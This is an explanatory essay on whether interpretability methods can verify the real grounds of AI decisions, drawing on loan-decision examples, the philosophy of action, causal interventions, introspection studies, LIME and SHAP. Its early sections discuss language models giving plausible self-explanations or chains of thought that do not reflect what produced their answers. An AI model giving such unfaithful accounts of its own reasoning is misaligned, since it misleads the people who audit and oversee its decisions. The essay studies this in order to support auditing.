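# Can Interpretability Verify the Real Grounds of an AI Decision?

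## What is the difference between explaining a decision and explaining its output?

Explaining a decision made by an artificial intelligence (AI) system means identifying what produced the output, while explaining the output only requires making it look sensible. An explanation that fits the output is easy to find, and the system itself will often supply one. Interpretability is the study of how an AI system gets from its input to its output. It is part of explainable AI, the wider effort to give people reasons for what such systems decide. Both exist because nobody writes the decision rules of a modern AI system by hand. Training sets them as millions or billions of numbers, which people can't read as reasons.

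### From input to output

A neural network calculates its output in stages called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts or the codes for the words in a sentence. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. This produces a new list of numbers. The second layer does the same to that list, and so on until the last layer gives the output. A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers it holds there while processing an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as the state of the computation at that layer. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to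 bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network computes an activation for every token position at every layer. It then gives a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. This loop produces everything the model writes, including a verdict on a loan and the paragraph that justifies the verdict.

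A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, can influence the answer because later runs take the earlier text as input. A self-explanation is an account of the decision that the model writes after it has answered, too late to influence the answer. The runs that produce it work from a text that already contains the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It* that nothing guarantees that this later computation is connected to whatever drove the decision. The model may be constructing a plausible story from the answer alone.

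### Grounds, and stories that fit

The grounds of a decision are the information and steps that produced it. Changing them would change the decision or how the system reached it. A rationalisation is an explanation built to fit a decision already made, without drawing on what produced it. Its claims about the world can all be true. If a model rejects an applicant because of their postcode and then cites a low income, the applicant's income may really be low. Philosophers disagree about what makes one true consideration, rather than another, the real reason.

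Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how closely it matches the process that produced the decision. In their thought experiment, a system answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system computed its answers.

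Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who rate an explanation are measuring its plausibility, and if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the process it describes.

The mismatch also occurs in practice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found language models' self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A model can also give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the bad reasoning behind it, which is far more useful to whoever has to fix the model.

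Anyone with a network's weights can inspect every number in its calculation, but can't tell just by looking which numbers amount to a reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why faithfulness is hard to measure, which is that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. The claim that nobody can observe the process directly is a little too strong for a network whose weights are available.

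### Two lenders with the same record

Suppose a bank's records cover applicants from two postcodes, one in the north of a city and one in the south. Every northern applicant earned at least 40,000 a year, and every southern applicant earned less. One lending model approves anyone who earns at least 40,000. Another ignores income and approves anyone from the north. Both models make the same decision on every applicant in the file, so an auditor cannot tell from the file which one the bank runs. The explanation "refused because of low income" fits every refusal by either model, but it gives the actual grounds only for the income model's refusals and is a rationalisation of the postcode model's.

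An auditor can tell the income model from the postcode model with an application, real or invented, that breaks the pattern in the file. If the applicant lives in the south and earns 55,000, the income model approves the loan and the postcode model refuses it. But a third model could require both a northern address and an income of 40,000, and a fourth could accept either, and both would also fit the file. Telling all four apart takes a second application, from a northerner who earns 25,000.

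| The model approves on | South, earns 55,000 | North, earns 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Approve | Refuse |
| Postcode | Refuse | Approve |
| Both together | Refuse | Refuse |
| Either one | Approve | Approve |

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created the same problem deliberately by filtering restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning "ambiance" was positive and every review without it was negative. A model trained on 4,038 of these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared. Another 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, like the well-paid southerner, served as test cases.

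A model's accuracy on past cases does not determine its next decision or the explanation for it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) deals with models that have nearly equal accuracy but conflict on individual cases, so that one denies a loan another would approve. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), such models also often differ in their attribution scores, which rate how much each input counted.

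In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It applies this requirement even when the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. A bank that used the postcode model therefore could not cite income as its reason for refusing credit.

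*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty partly to a worry about discrimination. If the stated reasons did not have to be faithful, a lender could disclose an innocuous one when a protected characteristic had decided the case. The duty survived the CFPB's 2025 and 2026 changes to its lending rules and guidance.

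### Two tests for even numbers

The auditor of the lending models needed better test cases. Sometimes no test case will do.

Consider two procedures that decide whether a whole number is even. The halving procedure divides the number by two, drops any fraction, doubles the result and checks whether it has the original number back. The last-digit procedure reads the final digit and looks it up in a table that marks 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as even. Any whole number *n* equals 10*k* + *d*, where *d* is its last digit. Since 10*k* is always even, *n* is even exactly when *d* is, and the two procedures agree on every number there is. An auditor with unlimited time and unlimited test cases would learn nothing about which one is running. (A stopwatch might help, since halving a long number takes longer, but then the auditor is measuring something besides the output.)

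The two procedures are easy to tell apart by their internal steps. Given 7,314, the halving procedure computes 3,657 along the way, which the last-digit procedure never does. We can test for this difference with an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable made to see what else changes. If we overwrite 3,657 with 3,656, the halving procedure doubles it to 7,312, finds that this doesn't match 7,314, and answers "odd". If we flip the last-digit procedure's table entry for 4, it calls 7,314 and every other number ending in 4 odd.

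This is why grounds have to include steps as well as information. The halving procedure works on the digits 7, 3 and 1, although changing them could not alter its verdict. "It looked only at the last digit" is therefore true only of the other procedure. Since both procedures give the same verdict on every input, testing inputs can't show which one was used.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that some work on faithfulness, including some tests of it, assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The same process does give the same predictions, at least in a system without randomness. But different processes can also give the same predictions. For example, one program can test whether a number is even by dividing it by two, and another by checking its last digit, and they will always agree.

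*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) draws a similar contrast for neural networks. The task is addition on a clock face with *p* hours. One system is a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies one shared rule to all pairs. Both assign exactly the same probabilities to the possible answers. Lžičař counts the independent ways small changes to each system can alter its predictions. Each pair has *p* possible answers whose probabilities must add up to one, which leaves *p* − 1 free values. The lookup table's predictions can change separately for each of the *p*² pairs, so its count is *p*²(*p* − 1). The shared rule's count is only *p* − 1, because any change to it affects the predictions for every pair. For *p* = 5, the counts are 100 and 4.

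Measurements on trained networks gave exactly these figures, but the same network yielded 100 or 4 depending on which changes the experimenter allowed. The count makes a hypothesis about the mechanism precise but does not reveal the mechanism itself.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one image shows its output for every input on the grid. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was conventionally trained to reproduce the finished image. Each neuron's output can also be drawn as an image, and these images look radically different in the two networks. The conventionally trained network splits single concepts into disconnected, redundant pieces.

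### Three levels of agreement

Two systems, or a system and an explanation of it, can therefore agree on the observed cases, as the lending models do; on all possible inputs, as the evenness procedures do; or on the internal steps as well. Each kind of agreement implies the ones before it but not the ones after it.

Cognitive science has older names for part of the scale. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Neither term covers agreement on a limited record, which is all that a file of past decisions can establish.

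| Level of agreement | Explanations that claim it | What would refute them |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases | A summary of past decisions | A recorded decision that breaks the summary |
| All possible inputs | A simple rule offered as a stand-in for the model; on a smaller range of inputs, an attribution score or a statement such as "with 15,000 more you would have got the loan" | An input, real or invented, on which the model's output differs from the prediction |
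| Internal steps | A description of a circuit (a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation); a self-explanation or chain of thought, if someone takes it as a record of how the answer came about | An intervention inside the model whose effect differs from the prediction |

Everyday explanations are often ambiguous. "We refused you because of your income" could mean that the bank usually refuses people with your income, that a raise would change the decision, or that the calculation used your income. Somebody has to say which is meant before anyone can test it.

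Even a claim about inputs alone can be ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a list of important inputs may mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to support it. For example, all four lending models refuse a southerner on 25,000. In the model that requires both a high enough income and a northern address, the low income is enough for a refusal, but a raise would not reverse the decision because the applicant would still have a southern address. A raise would reverse the refusal in the model that requires only one of the two conditions. The low income alone is not enough for a refusal in that model, because a northerner on the same pay gets the loan.

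It is also difficult to decide how finely to describe a network's internal steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks trained on clock-face addition learn different algorithms depending on small changes in their design. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, but the "Clock" networks add the two angles, while the "Pizza" networks average the two points and find the slice that contains the midpoint.

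Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded a trained network of each kind from that project and found the same flat disc of values in the first layer of neurons after the supposed split. They concluded that the two designs implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion by describing the steps more coarsely. It argued that the circuits may differ in detail and still carry out one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

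These networks are tiny and all their weights are available, yet specialists still disagreed about whether the steps were the same. We need to specify the level of detail in a claim about internal steps before an experiment can support or refute it. In early work toward making such comparisons routine, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what the interpretation is.

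### One decision, a disposition, a training history

"Why did it do that?" can also mean different things. Šekrst and Geld retell a case in which early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. One question is what happened during a particular reply, and the answer lies in the activations of that run. Another is which prompts trigger the mistake and how often, which concerns the model's general disposition. A third is how the model came to have this disposition. Anthropic's researchers traced it to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Even if that explanation is entirely correct, it doesn't establish what happened inside any single reply.

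Knowing a system's disposition is also not enough to explain a single decision. Some lenders score applicants by formula and pass the successful ones to a loan officer. Under the CFPB interpretation, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the officer rejects someone who passed the formula, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the formula had considered the same factors. A correct account of how the formula weighs income would not explain that rejection. The search for real grounds is mainly about single decisions like this one, and facts about dispositions and training serve as evidence of what happened in each case.

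## What makes a reason the real reason for a decision?

A person can have a good reason for a decision and still make it for a different reason. Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant who earns very little and once insulted her at a party. The low income would justify the refusal, but she may have refused because of the insult. The most widely accepted view in philosophy is that her real reason is the one that caused her decision in the right way. Nobody has managed to say in general what the right way is. This is easier for a single decision, because whoever explains it can specify how they think the reason caused it.

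### Justifying, motivating and explaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates three things that people call reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is what the agent takes to favour the act and acts on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the act happened.

A government may have a good normative reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax would reduce child obesity. But its ministers may back the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Proving that the tax reduces obesity would not show why the ministers voted for it.

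Motivating and explanatory reasons differ when the agent is mistaken. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the murder. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but that can't explain the murder because it never happened. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believed she had been unfaithful.

### Why having a reason is not enough

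The modern debate grew out of "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argues that a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards acts of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and believes that this act is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Davidson calls such explanations "rationalizations", without implying that they are false.

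Davidson's central point is that a person can have a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells too. Both desires make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut, so making sense of the trip can't be what makes the haircut his real reason. Davidson's answer is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda didn't. Anyone who rejects this answer has to explain in some other way the difference between having a reason and acting for it.

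Davidson's opponents thought that reasons explain an action by making sense of it, rather than by causing it. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we see the movement as part of a familiar practice. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that a driver could have a reason to signal and yet raise his arm for some other reason. His opponents also argued that causes must be separate from their effects, whereas the intention to signal is part of what makes the movement a signal. Davidson replied that they were confusing events with descriptions of them. We call a burn "sunburn" because the sun caused it, but the sun is still separate from the burn.

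A further objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people with a given desire will act on it. Davidson answered that he could be certain a rock broke a window without knowing a law for predicting which blows break which windows. If he is right, we can establish the cause of a single decision without a general theory of the decision-maker.

Some philosophers still reject the causal answer and explain acts by their goals. They can tell real reasons from idle ones by asking what the person would have done without each reason. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, she ate it for her health. These philosophers deny that such facts about what she would have done depend on causes. But both camps would check an explanation in much the same way, by varying the supposed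 reason and seeing what happens to the decision.

Davidson also thinks that asking the agent isn't enough to establish the real reason. He imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made them do it.

### The climber who lets go

A desire and belief can cause an action without being the person's reason for it. In a later essay, Davidson describes a climber who holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused it, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

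The causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. A man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

One reply is that the intention must cause the movement directly. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, objects that this rules out too much, since ordinary deliberate movements also have a gap between the mental event and the movement. Another reply is that the result must come about as the agent planned, which excludes the gunman's case because his plan didn't involve pigs. But Keil observes that events always differ from our plans in some details, and most of these differences don't matter.

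Other philosophers would leave the matter to neuroscience, which might find that something had gone wrong in the climber's control of his hand. Keil doubts that this could work for the gunman, whose brain and body worked as they should. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine. Side effects are the effects nobody wanted, and no physical property sets them apart. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues instead that the well-known examples all violate a constraint called proportionality, which roughly requires a cause to include just enough detail to account for its effect.

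The most useful reply for an experimenter appeals to how sensitive the behavior is to circumstances. Someone who lets go of a rope deliberately would pull harder if the rope were sticky, and would change tactics on noticing that a safety latch tied it to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would slip the same way in either case. An experimenter can therefore at least vary the circumstances and check whether the behavior adjusts.

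None of these replies is generally accepted. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action, and Keil defends his pessimism. Conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant case would amount to a law without exceptions connecting thoughts with behaviour, and Davidson believed no such law exists.

An auditor doesn't need a general definition. Suppose a lending program refuses an applicant who earns 9,500 a year. The program is written to read a five-digit income, so her four-digit income shifts the next field out of place, and the program reads part of a phone number as an enormous debt. The bank says the program compared her income with the repayments. Her low income caused the refusal and might well have justified it, but the bank's explanation is false because the program never made that comparison.

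### What a belief rests on

Philosophers who study knowledge face the same problem with beliefs. A juror may have heard excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe in his guilt only out of prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The three main accounts of this relation each have counterexamples.

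On the causal account, a belief rests on whatever reason causes it in an appropriate way. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave an example of a deviant causal chain, in which one belief causes another in the wrong way. A man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

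Keith Lehrer objected that a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client has almost certainly committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards and reads in them that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never overcome his wish to see the case closed, so he believes the client is innocent of the eighth only because of the cards. Lehrer nevertheless thought that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge, and that the belief must therefore rest on it.

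Marshall Swain's counterfactual account fits the lawyer's case. On this account, roughly, a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. But the account has trouble with a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. If she had never made the measurement but somehow still held both beliefs, her belief about the swing could have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her calculation, when she actually based the calculation on the length.

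On doxastic (belief-based) accounts, a belief rests on whatever the believer considers a good reason for it. A counterexample is Ezekiel, a hypothetical cult member who believes everything his leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel agrees. But this doesn't make his belief that it is raining rest on his belief in God.

The causal account is the right place to start for finding out what produced a decision, even if Lehrer is right about knowledge. The lawyer's argument may justify his belief, but the cards convinced him, and an explanation that mentioned only the argument would hide this.

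### What counts as a cause

To test a causal claim, we need to know what it predicts. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the interventionist account, on which *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. A falling barometer goes with storms, for example, but forcing the needle down wouldn't cause one, because air pressure drives both.

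The intervention has to be clean. Suppose an auditor edits the income on a loan application to see whether income affects the decision. Her edit counts as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

1. The edit alone fixes the income figure, so whatever determined the figure before no longer does.
2. The edit affects the decision only through the income, if at all. It fails this condition if the software notices the edit and refuses the form as suspicious. Drug trials have the same problem when taking any pill makes patients feel better.
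3. Whatever leads the auditor to make the edit doesn't also affect the decision by another route. It would if she raised incomes only on applications from the north, and the model favoured the north.
4. The edit leaves the decision's other causes, such as the postcode, as they were.

The effect of the change is the difference between the two outcomes, *Y*(do *x*) − *Y*(do *x*′), where "do" means that an intervention set the value. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, raising a southern applicant's income from 25,000 to 55,000 has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 in a model that decides by income, and 0 − 0 = 0 in a model that decides by postcode.

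This account doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, since the four conditions mention causes. Woodward argues that this circularity is harmless. The auditor must know something about how her edit works, but she doesn't need to know already whether income affects the decision.

This test can also miss a cause. Suppose every extra 1,000 of income directly adds 2 points to a credit score, but also raises the model's estimate of how much the applicant will borrow by one unit, and each unit of that estimate subtracts 2 points. The two effects cancel, so income has no total effect on the score, however much the auditor changes it. If she uses a second intervention to hold the borrowing estimate fixed, each extra 1,000 adds 2 points, which shows that income is a direct cause of the score.

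### When something else would have done it anyway

Checking whether an AI would have decided otherwise without a given reason therefore isn't a perfect test of whether it acted on that reason. The test also fails when a decision has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle might stand on the corner legs alone or on the middle leg alone. If the middle leg is removed, the table stays up, although that leg was helping to support it.

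A related case is pre-emption, where a backup cause would have acted but didn't need to. One gunman shoots a victim while another waits, ready to fire if the first doesn't. The victim would have died anyway, but only the first gunman killed him. Woodward's solution is to combine interventions. If we also keep the second gunman from firing, as in the actual case, the victim's death depends on whether the first one fires. Similarly, when switching off a gene would make a backup take over, geneticists first fix the backup in its inactive state.

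Suppose a lender requires both a northern address and an income of at least 40,000. One version of its program always checks both. Another checks income first and stops if the applicant fails. The two versions give the same answer to every possible application. Both refuse a southerner who earns 25,000, but the second does so without checking the address.

| Change to the refused application | Program that runs both checks | Program that stops after a failed income check |
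|---|---|---|
| Raise the income to 55,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Raise the income, and hold the address check to what it did in the original run | Refuse | Approve |
| Raise the income and move the applicant north | Approve | Approve |

In the program that stops early, income was the only ground for the refusal. The address would have counted against the applicant, but the program never checked it. In the program that runs both checks, income and address were both grounds, and changing either one alone changes how the program reaches the refusal but not the refusal itself. Only the test in the middle row distinguishes the two programs, and it requires access to the address check inside them.

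### Sincere explanations that miss

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes one account of basing that appeals to the reasons people would give in defence of their beliefs. If the reasons people would give determined what moved them, their sincere explanations would seldom be wrong, but psychologists have found considerable error in such explanations.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people apply a theory about what usually causes that kind of behaviour. They get the answer right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but even then they haven't observed it.

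Much of their evidence came from other psychologists' experiments. In one, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were fake. Yet they reported no less fear of snakes. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. They then said they had held the new opinion all along.

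Nisbett and Wilson also asked many researchers who had run such studies whether people's reports matched their behaviour. Only three could still supply the correlations, and all three were close to zero. These results mainly show that people can miss a change in their own attitudes, which isn't quite the same as giving a wrong reason.

PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a study in which researchers asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

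This is strong evidence about the group but weaker evidence about any one shopper. Suppose 100 people had chosen between the two end pairs, and 80 had picked the last one. Without any effect of position we would expect a 50-50 split, so position changed at least 30 of the 80 choices, but we can't tell from the totals which 30. Position might also have worked by making the last pair look better. In that case, "it looked nicer" would describe a real step in the decision but omit the effect of position that led to it.

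*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Earlier critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. These critics also found that some of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistics, and a reanalysis of one found that its participants had some access to their own reasoning.

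Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that psychologists constantly cited the 1977 article but had no research programme that continued it. In their best-known experiment on what they called choice blindness, published in 2005, 120 people picked the more attractive face from each of a series of paired photographs of women. On a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the switches, even counting the ones they reported afterwards. Many explained a choice they had never made. One man praised the earrings of the woman he had rejected, although the woman he had picked wore none.

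Those earrings can't have been his reason, so a choice blindness experiment can show that an individual explanation is false, which the stocking study can't. But the experimenter had misled him by switching the photographs. The experiment therefore shows that people can give convincing reasons without drawing on what moved them, but not that they do so when nobody has misled them. The explanations people gave for switched and unswitched photographs were very similar, so it is hard to tell a real report from an invented one by reading it, however common each kind is.

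### Reasons, or only causes?

People want things and believe things. Whether an AI system has reasons of its own, or only causes, is a further dispute.

A sceptic can argue that an AI model has no reasons of its own. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to see an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason of his own, though a terrible one. The lesion is a reason why Jessie has her beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them. On this view, a lending model is in Jessie's position. A low income changes a sum and the sum falls below a threshold, but nothing in the process strikes the model as a point in favour of refusing. The model therefore lacks the pro attitude that Davidson's account requires.

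The best reply is that a description at this level would rule out human reasons too, since brain cells also add up signals and fire at thresholds. Davidson accepted that the laws behind our actions might be neurological, chemical or physical, but still held that our reasons cause our actions. On this view, whether a system has reasons depends on how its states work together. If a system carries the information that an income is low, chooses what to do by combining that information with a goal, and would choose differently if either changed, then it has states that function as a belief and a desire. It doesn't need to be able to reflect on them, since young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

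The sceptic seems right about the simple lending models, which have nothing that works like a goal. The reply is more persuasive for systems that pursue an aim through many steps and adapt to obstacles. But we don't have to settle the dispute to check grounds, such as whether a low income produced the refusal by falling below a threshold. "The model refused because it wanted to protect the bank" adds a claim about a goal, which needs its own evidence, such as whether the model would still refuse if refusing would harm the bank.

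### Three conditions for an explanation by grounds

An explanation that cites some factor as the ground of a decision must meet three conditions:

1. The system represented the factor. It carried the information, in a form that later steps could use, during the run that produced the decision.
2. The factor made a difference. An intervention on it would change the decision or how the system reached it, if necessary while other interventions hold backup or cancelling causes still.
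3. It made that difference by the route the explanation states.

The address fails the first condition in the program that stops early, because it was on the form but the program never read it. Larry's wish for cream soda meets the first condition but fails the second. The income of 9,500 meets both, since the program read it and a five-digit income would have prevented the mix-up. It fails the third condition because the program never compared it with the repayments.

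| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system represented the factor | A state inside the system that changes with the factor, even when everything correlated with the factor stays the same | The system never received the information, or lost it before deciding |
| The factor made a difference | A clean intervention on it changes the decision or the steps leading to it | Nothing changes, even with backup and cancelling causes held still |
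| It worked by the stated route | Blocking the stated step removes the effect, and changing that step alone reproduces it | The effect survives when the step is blocked, or runs through a step the explanation leaves out |

How many of the program's steps an explanation should include depends partly on who it is for. A refused applicant may only need to know that the program compared her income with the repayments, while an engineer looking for the misplaced field needs to know every step.

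## How much can be verified from inputs and outputs alone?

An auditor who can run a model as often as she likes, but can't look inside it, can verify that an input mattered to a decision, though not the route by which it mattered. The best-known methods of explainable AI have the same limit. They treat the model as a function *f* that turns a case *x*, made up of variables such as income and age, into an output *f*(*x*). Each method describes one way the output depends on the variables, and people often draw conclusions that the result doesn't support.

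### A simple model that fits nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain what a classifier saw in a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum *g*, which adds a fixed number of points for each visible patch, that makes this total error as small as possible:

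Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *z* runs over the copies, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the patches with the most points, and a cap on the number of patches keeps it short.

A correct LIME result supports the claim that a short weighted sum predicts the model's output, to within a measured error, for copies close to this case that are altered in the same way. Anyone can test the claim on fresh copies. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the method can fail in two ways. The model's output may change too irregularly near the case for any weighted sum to fit. Image patches may also be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image.

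To test whether people could use these explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experimenters knew the highlights were right because they had planted the flaw. But the same students answered twice, and no comparison group saw arbitrary highlights, so a second look may explain part of the change.

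LIME also exposed a flaw already present in a dataset. A text classifier trained on it distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on the word "Posting". Of the training messages containing that word, 99% were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57%.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each variable a share of the credit for an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the variables of the case one at a time. Each variable earns the change in the expected output at the moment it appears. Since that change depends on what came before, SHAP averages over every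 possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the credit given to variable *i*, *F* is the set of all variables, and the sum runs over every set *S* of variables that doesn't include *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the expected output when we know only the variables in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of all the variables in which exactly the variables in *S* come before *i*.

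Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of assigning additive credits has all three of these properties. The credits and the average output add up to the actual output. A missing variable gets no credit. If a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are present, its credit does not fall.

The proof determines how to divide the credit once we have *v*, but not how to fill in the hidden variables. Lundberg and Lee defined *v* by averaging over cases that share the revealed values. In practice they approximated this by treating the variables as independent, which is much easier to compute.

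### Two variables that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a very small example to show how much depends on this choice. A model receives two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1. In the data, half the cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1), so A and B are always equal. The model outputs A and ignores B. For the case (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between A and B.

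The conditional version of SHAP fills in a hidden variable from cases that share the revealed value. The interventional version sets the revealed variable, as if someone had changed the input, and draws the hidden one from the whole data set.

| Revealed | Conditional *v* | Interventional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the row for B. In the data, A is always 1 when B is 1, so the expected output in the conditional version is 1. Setting B to 1 by hand does not change A, so the expected output in the interventional version is still 0.5.

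With two variables there are two orders, and each gets a weight of ½. The conditional credits are:

- A: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25
- B: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The interventional credits are:

- A: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- B: ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

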